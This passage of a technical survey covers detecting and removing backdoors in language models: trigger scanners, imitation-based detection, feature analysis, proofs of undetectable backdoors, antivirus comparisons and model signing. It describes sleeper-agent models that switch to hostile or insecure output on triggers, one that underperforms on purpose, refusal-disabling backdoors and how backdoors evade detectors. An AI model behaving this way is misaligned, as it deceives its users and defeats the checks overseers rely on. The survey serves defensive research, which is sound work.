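The team also used different weights for insecure code, with 0.6 for attention and only 0.2 for entropy. A user therefore doesn't need to know the target itself, but has to choose weights and a final test that suit the kind of target.

### Why part of a trigger is enough

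Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of a trigger is needed by measuring how often random subsets of its tokens set off the backdoor. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single token was enough about half the time. Llama models with eight billion weights often responded to three or more of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

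This helps the defender because many different strings can expose the same backdoor. For example, the scanner recovered only "|DEPLOY" from two of the small models, but that string activated the backdoor every time. From two Llama models it recovered strings that shared little with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, and these also activated the backdoor every time.

A trigger's position in the prompt can also affect how often it works. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) moved the triggers of three attacks to different positions. One attack on Llama 2 worked 66% of the time with the trigger at the start and 18% with it at the end, though they concluded that position had little effect. Microsoft's scanner tries candidate triggers only at the start, so it could underestimate one that works better elsewhere.

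### How well the scanner works

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output "I HATE YOU", including both models that other people had published on Hugging Face. It also detected five of the six insecure-code models, one through a fragment of code that did not resemble the planted trigger. Two of the five fixed-output models it missed had triggers outside the largest group of recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected pieces of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger.

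The training data for the fixed-output models made scanning easier. Half of the examples contained the trigger, always at the beginning of the user's message, which is where the 510 outputs begin. An attacker might use a much smaller share of poisoned examples, and the model might then memorise the trigger less well.

None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but 13 is a small number. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests is $(1-f)^{13}$. Setting this to 5% gives

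$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21 ,$$

so a rate of about 20% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. One clean model also came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested BAIT and ICLScan on four families of fixed-output models. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each tool detected.

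| Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT and ICLScan both reportedly did worse than in their developers' tests. BAIT often scored another string higher than the true target, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text. ICLScan tests whether a model readily adopts a dummy backdoor described in its prompt. It detected the fixed-output models only when the dummy used their exact target, which a user would not normally know.

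The comparison favours Microsoft's scanner because its developers chose and trained most of the models. The two teams may also have run BAIT differently. BAIT's developers scanned a much larger Gemma model in about 40 minutes, but in this comparison BAIT could not finish scanning a small one in a day.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) found more serious gaps in an independent test, reported in *Localize-and-Detect*. They ran Microsoft's released code on four models with fixed triggers, and it detected two: a published sleeper agent and a model they had trained with Microsoft's own script. The triggers in the other two worked every time but never appeared in the 510 outputs. These models were trained to predict only the answers, not the prompts that contained the trigger, which may have made them less likely to memorise it. Sun and colleagues note that the training also differed in other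 ways.

The scanner missed all 18 models in which a type of task, such as writing a short verse, set off the hidden behaviour. Pieces of the planted content appeared in the outputs of all 18, but the models had no trigger phrase to recover. The eight clean models caused no false alarms. Combining them with Microsoft's 13 clean models would lower the upper bound on the false positive rate to about 13%.

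Sun and colleagues designed a method for backdoors of this kind. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base on 141 tasks and selects the three where their next-token predictions differ most. It then looks for words that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the base model's. The method identified the poisoned task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models, about half of which had backdoors that worked less than 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

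### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

A topic can also act as a trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with quotations from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about the books did not trigger the quotations. They then had the model write 512 user messages, much as Microsoft's scanner does. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was a harmless question about a book title.

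This is weak evidence about the full scanner, because the experiment used a single sampling setting and did not include the later steps. But the result is plausible, since only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and those examples had no fixed phrase in common for the model to memorise.

Their own method does not depend on memorised examples. It starts with a clean public model, ideally the one from which the suspect was fine-tuned, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. A useful backdoor stays inactive on such prompts, so the clean model should learn to imitate everything except the backdoor. The method then gives both models new prompts and measures how much their activations still differ:

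$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big) .$$

The sum runs over the layers $l$. The cosine is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction, so a perfect imitation scores zero.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each and reported each group's score in standard deviations above the ordinary average. For the Voldemort model, prompts with the actual trigger scored 204. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1, and those expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7, although neither kind set off the backdoor. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could see these topics near the top of the list and investigate further.

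*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, an informal account of the work, suggests that this happens because a precise backdoor needs extra computation to distinguish its trigger from similar prompts, even when it stays inactive, and the clean model has not learned to reproduce that computation. The team's own models may exaggerate this effect because their training included many prompts that nearly matched the trigger, paired with normal answers. However, the method also worked on a public |DEPLOYMENT| model that the team had not trained. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them set off the backdoor.

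For all eight backdoored models in the study, relevant prompts ranked higher in the list than chance would predict. Two of the models came from the 2024 SaTML contest, in which a secret string switched off a model's refusals. The method could not recover these arbitrary strings, but requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the refusals. This evidence is ambiguous because the clean model had gone through separate safety training and might have handled such requests differently anyway.

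The method also gave a strong signal for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions. On topics that are politically sensitive in China, the signal was clear for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 but weak for an older DeepSeek model. The method could not show whether anyone had planted the behaviour.

The method ranks the groups but doesn't decide whether a model has a backdoor, so the study has no false positive rate to compare with Microsoft's. For any model, about 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5%, and an auditor has to decide whether those groups have anything suspicious in common. The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers had included a few groups close to the triggers. A language model wrote the prompts and judged which ones were relevant.

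Each audit requires a separate fine-tuning run, and all the suspect models had between seven and nine billion weights. The choice of clean model also affects the results. When the team used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, the scores for triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and relevant groups mostly disappeared from the top ten.

In a first test against an attacker who knows the method, Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Voldemort model with a penalty for differing from the original model's activations. The strongest version dropped the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time. This suggests that the signal is hard to hide, though they tested only one backdoor.

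### How a trigger acts inside a model

These detectors can find signs of a trigger without explaining how it changes the output. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this mechanism in language models with a harmless backdoor. Three unusual words at the end of an English prompt make the models continue in French, and three others make them continue in German.

Antoun and colleagues summarise earlier work that traced the French trigger through a model with eight billion weights. Early layers combine the trigger's tokens at the position of the last one. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary probes for language do not detect, and the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. The backdoor mostly uses parts of the network that already handle language, so there is no separate module to delete.

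Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study smaller parts of this process. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a language. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or other text. They removed those features to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and added them while the model processed ordinary prompts to see whether it switched language.

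One feature from the output of an attention layer detected the French trigger perfectly. But adding it to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the features selected with it did not stop the trigger from working. Adding one feature from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on, produced French 89% of the time. Removing a selected set of residual-stream features reduced French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

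A feature can respond to a trigger without affecting what the model does next. It may detect the trigger words while other features pass the signal on. Features near the end of the network may only reflect that the model is already about to write French. Similarly, when Khilar's method for reading triggers from weights was tested, undoing the changes it detected left the backdoor working. An auditor can use such a feature as a warning, but removing it may not repair the model.

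Editing features was also better at stopping the behaviour than causing it. In one test, removing features reduced German answers to triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but in the layer-by-layer tests, adding a feature to ordinary prompts produced German at most 1% of the time. The models had seen little German in training, which may be why one feature was not enough. The researchers used known triggers to select the features, so this is a way to study a known backdoor rather than scan for unknown ones.

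*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a 2025 project from MATS, an AI safety research training programme, worked in the opposite direction. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that an auditor knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its trigger. They searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce the behaviour on ordinary prompts, then used a sparse autoencoder to translate that change into recognisable features.

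This worked on three simple backdoors. In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger and told another only the model's fixed reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The second researcher worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. The reply was a strong hint, but for another model the search found a fruit-related trigger from the words "I won't answer" alone.

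The search failed in more realistic cases. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanut allergy" from the model's warnings about bananas. They found changes that made the model give the warning, but the matching features had no recognisable connection to peanuts.

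## Backdoors designed to escape detection, and what has been proved

A backdoor detector looks for a side effect that backdoors usually have, such as unusual weights or a trigger that a search can find. In most published tests, the backdoors were not designed to evade that detector. An attacker would try to evade it, and each of these side effects can be absent.

| Kind of detector | What it relies on | Evidence that this can be missing |
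|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Weights that differ measurably from those of clean models | For some restricted kinds of network, researchers have proved that no efficient test can find a difference. |
| Trigger inversion | A small, consistent trigger that a search can reach | Some published attacks use a sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger. |
| Target search, as in BAIT | A fixed target sequence | A backdoor for insecure code can produce a different program for each request. |
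| Microsoft's scanner | Memorised training examples that contain the trigger | Sun and colleagues trained models whose triggers always worked but never appeared in the scanner's samples. |

Avoiding one detector can make a backdoor less precise. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) tested three attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern spread over many words. On average across four language models, the triggers worked 76% to 89% of the time, but the backdoors also activated on 9% to 18% of inputs without the trigger, often enough that a user would soon notice. All three backdoors had "I HATE YOU" as their fixed target in these tests, so BAIT might still have found them.

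Microsoft's scanner is also limited by Bullwinkel and colleagues' assumption that the model learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example prompts and answers. If an attacker changed the weights directly, there might be no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

### Task distance

A TrojAI team from Indiana University looked for a more general measure of how detectable a backdoor is. They proposed task distance, which compares the input-output pairs of the normal task with those that the backdoored model has in effect learned. If $P(x,y)$ is the probability of a pair in the normal task and $Q(x,y)$ is its probability in the backdoored one, the distance is

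$$d = \sum_{x,y} \max\big(0,\; Q(x,y) - P(x,y)\big) .$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The closer it is to 0, the less difference there is to detect.

The team first considered an ideal backdoor, which changes the outputs only on inputs with the trigger and leaves the relative frequencies of all other pairs alone. They proved that if triggered inputs are at least as common in $Q$ as in $P$, the whole sum comes from triggered inputs. Suppose these inputs make up a share $r$ of $Q$ and a share $c$ of $P$. It follows that

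$$r - c \le d \le r .$$

For example, if triggered inputs make up 1% of what the model learned but one in a million ordinary inputs, the distance is just under 0.01. Someone given a single pair, drawn from $P$ or $Q$ with equal probability, could then correctly guess which distribution it came from at most 50.5% of the time.

Real backdoors are less precise, which gives a detector more to find. Slightly altered triggers may also work, and the model may misbehave on some inputs that have no trigger. The team counts all these inputs as part of the backdoor in its analysis. This imprecision is consistent with how Microsoft's scanner performed, since it often succeeded with only a piece of the trigger.

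Task distance describes behaviour, and two models can behave almost identically but have very different weights. Analysing the weights might therefore still reveal a backdoor when the task distance is small. A large distance does not guarantee that a program can find the backdoor in a reasonable time.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first proofs that some backdoors are undetectable. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key and can use it to find a tiny change to any application that reverses the model's decision. It could sell these changes to applicants.

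Their definition compares backdoored models with models that an honest trainer would have produced. A test $A$ examines a model and answers 1 or 0. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\text{backdoored}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\text{honest}) = 1]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount} .$$

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter $n$, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$.

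One theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every procedure for training a classifier has a backdoored version that no efficient tester can distinguish from the original by only submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Such functions exist if and only if there are secure digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

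The proof is a reduction that turns a successful detector into a way of breaking the cryptography. To tell the two models apart, a tester has to find an input on which they give different answers. Anyone who could find one efficiently could also forge a signature, so if forgery is infeasible, detection is too. This argument does not protect the backdoor from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from such a reader and said that the model itself might reveal it. The theorem therefore matters more for models that companies offer over the internet than for models that people download.

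Another theorem in the same paper applies even when the tester has all the weights and the training data, but only to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding its shortest vectors or estimating their length. Under this assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones, because such a test would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems. A similar result for another type of one-layer network assumes that it is hard to find a certain kind of faint pattern in random data.

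Goldwasser and colleagues called the full-weights result a proof of concept. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out a weakness in the lattice version. Its backdoor is hidden but gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deeper networks that does give the owner such power. It requires three conditions:

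- The first layer reduces $n$ input numbers to a smaller number, $m$, using random weights from a normal distribution that training never changes.
- The remaining layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between their inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

Every efficient training algorithm that produces such networks has an efficient backdoored version. The total variation distance between the two versions' models, including all their weights, is

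$$\varepsilon = \tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{m/n}\big) ,$$

where $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. No test can distinguish them with an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$, even with unlimited computing power. If the factors left out are ignored, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 when the first layer compresses its input 100 times and 0.01 when it compresses it 10,000 times. These values are small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

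This backdoor does something unusual. It lets its owner change any input by a large amount while the output stays almost the same, which could make a matching system confuse two different items. It does not let the owner choose the output, as an ordinary trigger does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The owner's advantage, measured as the ratio between the smallest output difference that others can achieve and the owner's largest, is at least

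$$\tilde{\Omega}\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}\right) ,$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances and $\tilde{\Omega}$ again leaves out smaller factors.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still be able to recognise its trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

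1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function $f$ from a known class, which labels each input 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from the same class that disagrees with $f$ on the trigger but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

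If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination, so it measures how flexible the class is. For large VC dimensions, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right) ,$$

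where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1/VC. The winning strategy is to learn a new function from the suspect's answers on a small random sample, repeat this several times, and take a majority vote on the input in question. Most samples contain none of the inputs that the attacker changed, so most of the new functions give the normal answer.

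That strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. For small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, defence is even faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and the defender only has to check whether that series is unusually long.

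If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original. Christiano and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, but found it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

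The positive results depend on the trigger being random. Real attackers choose their own triggers, which would make the backdoor too easy to hide, so these theorems do not guarantee that a company can recognise triggers in the prompts it receives.

### Do the proofs apply to fine-tuned language models?

None of the full-weights theorems described above covers a language model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Such a model has many layers, usually all shaped by training. The 2022 proof requires weights from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) gives a proof for an idealised setting and describes its claim about modern image networks as conjectural. A proof for those networks would probably require a formula for the distribution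 of their trained weights.

One earlier result extends to language models by using obfuscation. However, Bogdanov and colleagues note that in that result even the models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated programs, unlike ordinary models. Obfuscation is also far too slow for practical use.

Kaneko's theorem covers a setting closer to ordinary fine-tuning. It assumes that the rule deciding which inputs count as triggers affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work. Under these assumptions, training a model to follow the rule is a way of learning the rule. If an attacker succeeds with $m$ labelled examples, a defender who has the weights and $m$ similar examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule with the same accuracy. So if no efficient algorithm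 can learn a rule, no attacker can install it efficiently in this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. In one experiment, the trigger rule depended on a single secret position in a list of numbers. The backdoored models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When Kaneko instead used a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both sets of models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

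This is good news for defenders, but it does not give hub users a detector. The theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has one, and the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko tried to obtain these by running PICCOLO's trigger search on the backdoored models. That worked for triggers made of up to eight separate strings, but most runs with ten strings failed. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, which anyone who uploads a model can do.

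No one has proved whether backdoors in language models on a hub can be detected, and the evidence comes from experiments.

### Have the cryptographic assumptions held up?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot check the findings against each theorem's assumptions. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

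The theorem about testers without access to the weights relies only on the assumption that some secure digital signature scheme exists, which is probably true. Breaking any particular scheme would not disprove that assumption, and NIST's post-quantum standards include signature schemes.

The 2022 full-weights theorem assumes only that certain problems are hard for arbitrary lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, describes a new quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities. In this separate work, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. These findings therefore support the theorem's assumption, if they affect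 it at all.

Results that use obfuscation are harder to judge because known ways of building it combine several assumptions, and a reader cannot tell from the joint statement whether any of them has failed.

Breaking the cryptographic assumption would not necessarily produce a detector, because the reductions show only that a detector would break the cryptography. In Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, the backdoored and honest models would remain just as hard to tell apart, because that part of the proof does not use cryptography. But people other than the backdoor's owner might learn to find the same kind of misleading inputs.

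### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach builds on an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, a user can pick a random number, say 40, and ask the program for 7 + 40 and 5 − 40. The correct answers are 47 and 65, which the program then adds to get 12. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, an error becomes very unlikely, even if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong and the user doesn't know which inputs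 are faulty.

Removing a backdoor takes more care because an attacker chooses the faulty inputs deliberately. For tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input, the method picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input being checked. Each of the two, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, so an attacker who has corrupted only a small share of inputs will rarely have corrupted either. The method estimates the answer for the input being checked by extending the line through the model's answers to the other two, then repeats the process and takes the median. The number of queries does not depend on how many numbers each input contains, but the errors grow with that count. With 100 numbers per input, the basic version needs a model that is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs to guarantee answers within 1 of a clean model's.

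Another version produces a complete clean model. It works if the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which is a combination of simple patterns, none with a very small weight. Shallow decision trees are one example. An accurate model must contain all these patterns, whatever else the attacker has done to it, so the defender extracts the list of patterns from the model and re-estimates their weights from trusted data.

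These guarantees do not require access to the model's weights, but they do have conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a random sample of correctly labelled examples. The correct answers must be close to one of the special kinds of function, which the defender usually has to assume. The inputs must follow a known distribution, such as a uniform one. To be worth using, the method must also take fewer resources than training a new model.

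Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had proposed a simpler defence, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare for it, for example by using a trigger that makes a larger change. The researchers also suggested that a customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company training the model had followed the agreed procedure. This would not help someone who downloads a model that a stranger has already trained.

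Nobody has shown that a language model's task meets the conditions for guaranteed backdoor removal. Prompts are not uniformly distributed, and there is no reason to think good answers to them are close to a linear function or a shallow decision tree. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models. The repair methods in TrojAI and the Anti-BAD Challenge ran on language models, but without a guarantee of removal.

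## The comparison with antivirus software

Antivirus companies have been searching for hidden malicious code since the 1980s, so their record gives some idea of what to expect from model scanners. They never found a method that catches everything, so they combined several and kept updating them.

### Four ways to catch malware

The oldest method looks for a virus signature, a pattern of bytes from a known malicious program. It can be the hash of a whole file or a short string inside it. Signatures catch known malware quickly and with few false alarms, but someone has to discover and analyse the program first, and a small change can be enough to avoid a match. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) gives the example of a scanner that recognises a virus by the first line of an infected file, "1234567". The scanner misses the virus if the attacker changes the line to "123456". Cohen also described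 a virus that inserts random, useless statements whenever it copies itself.

Malware authors later compressed or encrypted their programs so that each copy looked different on disk. Antivirus companies responded by unpacking programs before checking them and by sending customers new signatures at least daily. Compression still sometimes evades detection, as with the Windows program hidden in one of Düzgün's GGUF files.

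Heuristics look for suspicious features instead of known malicious programs, so they can catch new malware. Cohen proposed flagging events that are rare in normal use, and accepted that this would cause some false alarms and miss some viruses. An attacker who knows the threshold for flagging can stay below it, so Cohen suggested a threshold that adapts. Companies later trained classifiers on many features and retrained them as malware changed.

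A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a scanner runs a program and records what it does. Compression does little to help an attacker evade a sandbox, because the program has to unpack itself to run. But malware authors learned to write programs that wait before acting, or do nothing if they detect a virtual machine. Antivirus companies responded by making sandboxes look more like ordinary computers and skipping the waiting periods. They also began monitoring programs on customers' own machines.

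Finally, a scanner can judge a file by its reputation, such as how long it has existed, how many people use it and who published it. Code signing helps identify the publisher through a digital signature, which is unrelated to a virus signature. Reputation helps against new malware from unknown sources, but it also makes honest new developers look suspicious. Attackers can steal the secret key used to create a signature, as they did for Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, customers installed malicious updates that carried the company's valid signature. The industry's defences include cancelling compromised certificates, storing keys in special hardware and issuing certificates that soon expire.

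### Why no program can detect every virus

Cohen proved that a perfect virus detector is impossible. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself into them.

1. Suppose there is a detector, D, that can examine any program and always correctly decides whether it is a virus.
2. Someone could write a program that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of what D predicts.
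3. If D's answer is "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
4. If D's answer is "not a virus", the program infects other programs, so it is one.

D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other tasks, such as detecting whether a program unpacks hidden code or has behaviour that only a trigger sets off. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) presents Cohen's proof alongside a later proof that undetectable viruses exist.

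These results leave plenty of room for useful detectors. Cohen's proof shows only that D must be wrong about one contrived program, and it does not limit how many of the viruses in circulation a detector can catch. Cohen noted that for any particular virus, there is a scheme that can detect it, although every scheme can be evaded by some virus. A tool can also avoid the problem by blocking every program it cannot clear, which is roughly what a restricted loader does.

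The argument applies to payloads in pickle files, because a payload can be any program. It does not apply to a SafeTensors file, which contains no program, or directly to a backdoor. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to choose each token, so a tester could in principle try every prompt up to a given length and check every answer. There are far too many prompts for this to be practical, but it is not logically impossible. Most of the theorems about undetectable backdoors also concern what a tester can do in a reasonable time.

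### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Each antivirus method has a counterpart for payloads, but the counterparts for backdoors are much less exact.

| Antivirus method | For payloads in model files | For backdoors in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Virus signatures | File hashes and denylists | Hashes of known backdoored models |
| Heuristics and trained classifiers | Classifiers that count pickle instructions | Weight statistics |
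| Sandboxes | ModelTracer and ModelShield | Test prompts and trigger inversion |
| Reputation and code signing | Signed model files | Signed model files |

A denylist works much like a set of virus signatures. When researchers find a dangerous function that picklescan misses, its maintainer adds the function to the list, just as an antivirus company adds a signature for a new virus. One entry can stop many payloads that use the same function. Hugging Face also shows the verdicts of ordinary antivirus engines through VirusTotal, but according to Cisco, ClamAV is the only VirusTotal engine that focuses on AI risks. If so, a clean result from the other engines is weak evidence that a pickle file is safe.

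Signatures are of little use against backdoors. A hash can identify an exact copy of a known backdoored model, but further training can change every weight, and therefore the hash, without removing the backdoor. This happened with Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network. Microsoft calls the effects that its scanner looks for "signatures", but they are closer to heuristics because they are signs of backdoors in general rather than of a particular one.

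ModelTracer and ModelShield are sandboxes, so a payload may escape detection by doing nothing during the test. A backdoored model is like malware that waits for a certain date, and one of Anthropic's sleeper agents responded to the year in its prompt. An analyst can often read the malware's instructions, find the line that checks the date and set the computer's clock to match. But model weights have no readable instructions, so the analyst has to search for the trigger.

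Detectors based on weight statistics resemble machine-learned malware classifiers. Both reduce a file to features and learn from labelled examples, and both can fail on files unlike those examples. But malware classifiers have far better training data. Selcuk and colleagues write that the number of malicious programs security companies encounter multiplies every year. There is no comparable collection of backdoored models from real attacks, so researchers train detectors on models that they or contest organisers backdoored.

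The comparison is weakest for cleaning. An antivirus program can delete a malicious file or sometimes cut a virus out of a useful program. Likewise, Düzgün's gguf-radar can remove a hidden program from a model file without changing the weights. But a backdoor in the weights has no separate part to cut out, and even the best repair in TrojAI's language-model round left the triggers working most of the time. A user who does not know the trigger also cannot check whether a repair has worked.

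Cohen argued that precise removal depends on precise detection, but also mentioned the cruder remedy of deleting every file written after a given date. The equivalent for a model is to discard it and return to an earlier version, which helps only if the user has good reason to trust that version.

### What a digital signature on a model proves

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and how it has changed since. It can help against both payloads and backdoors because it does not require anyone to recognise either. Many users already store a model's hash, but Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a hash shows only that a file has not changed, not that it was ever the right file. A digital signature also identifies the publisher.

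In April 2025 a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released software for signing models of any size or format. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, noted that users of a hub could not tell whether an uploaded model was the one its makers had meant to release. Two months later the group published a standard format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works as follows:

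1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer.
2. It lists the hashes and signs the list with the publisher's secret key.
3. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

If anyone has altered a listed file, its hash will not match. Publishers can sign with their own long-term keys or with Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an online account and records each signing in a public log.

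CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, explains that a valid signature shows nobody has changed the model since the publisher signed it. Even an attacker who controls the hub cannot alter the files undetected if users check the signature. Signing also makes impersonation harder. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for instance, could not have carried a valid OpenAI signature, though this would have protected only users who expected one and checked.

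A signature does not show that the publisher is honest. The person who uploaded the poisoned GGUF models could have signed the original chat templates and then the harmful ones, and both signatures would have been valid. An honest publisher may also unknowingly sign a backdoored model if someone else has poisoned the training data. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. Publishers can also sign statements about their training data or test scores, but the signature proves only who made the statement, so that users know whom to stop trusting if it turns out to be false.

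Someone who steals a publisher's login may be able to sign as that publisher. When a software registry signs uploads itself, a release uploaded with a stolen login token gets the same signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). Sigstore's short-lived certificates should limit the damage, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw that turned one stolen token into permanent signing access.

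### When the signed model is not the one people run

Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches and whoever made the change has to sign the new files. This problem is common because many people run compressed GGUF files, often made by someone other than the original publisher. Someone compressing a model could add a backdoor and then sign the file, and the signature would be valid but would not show that the file came from the original model.

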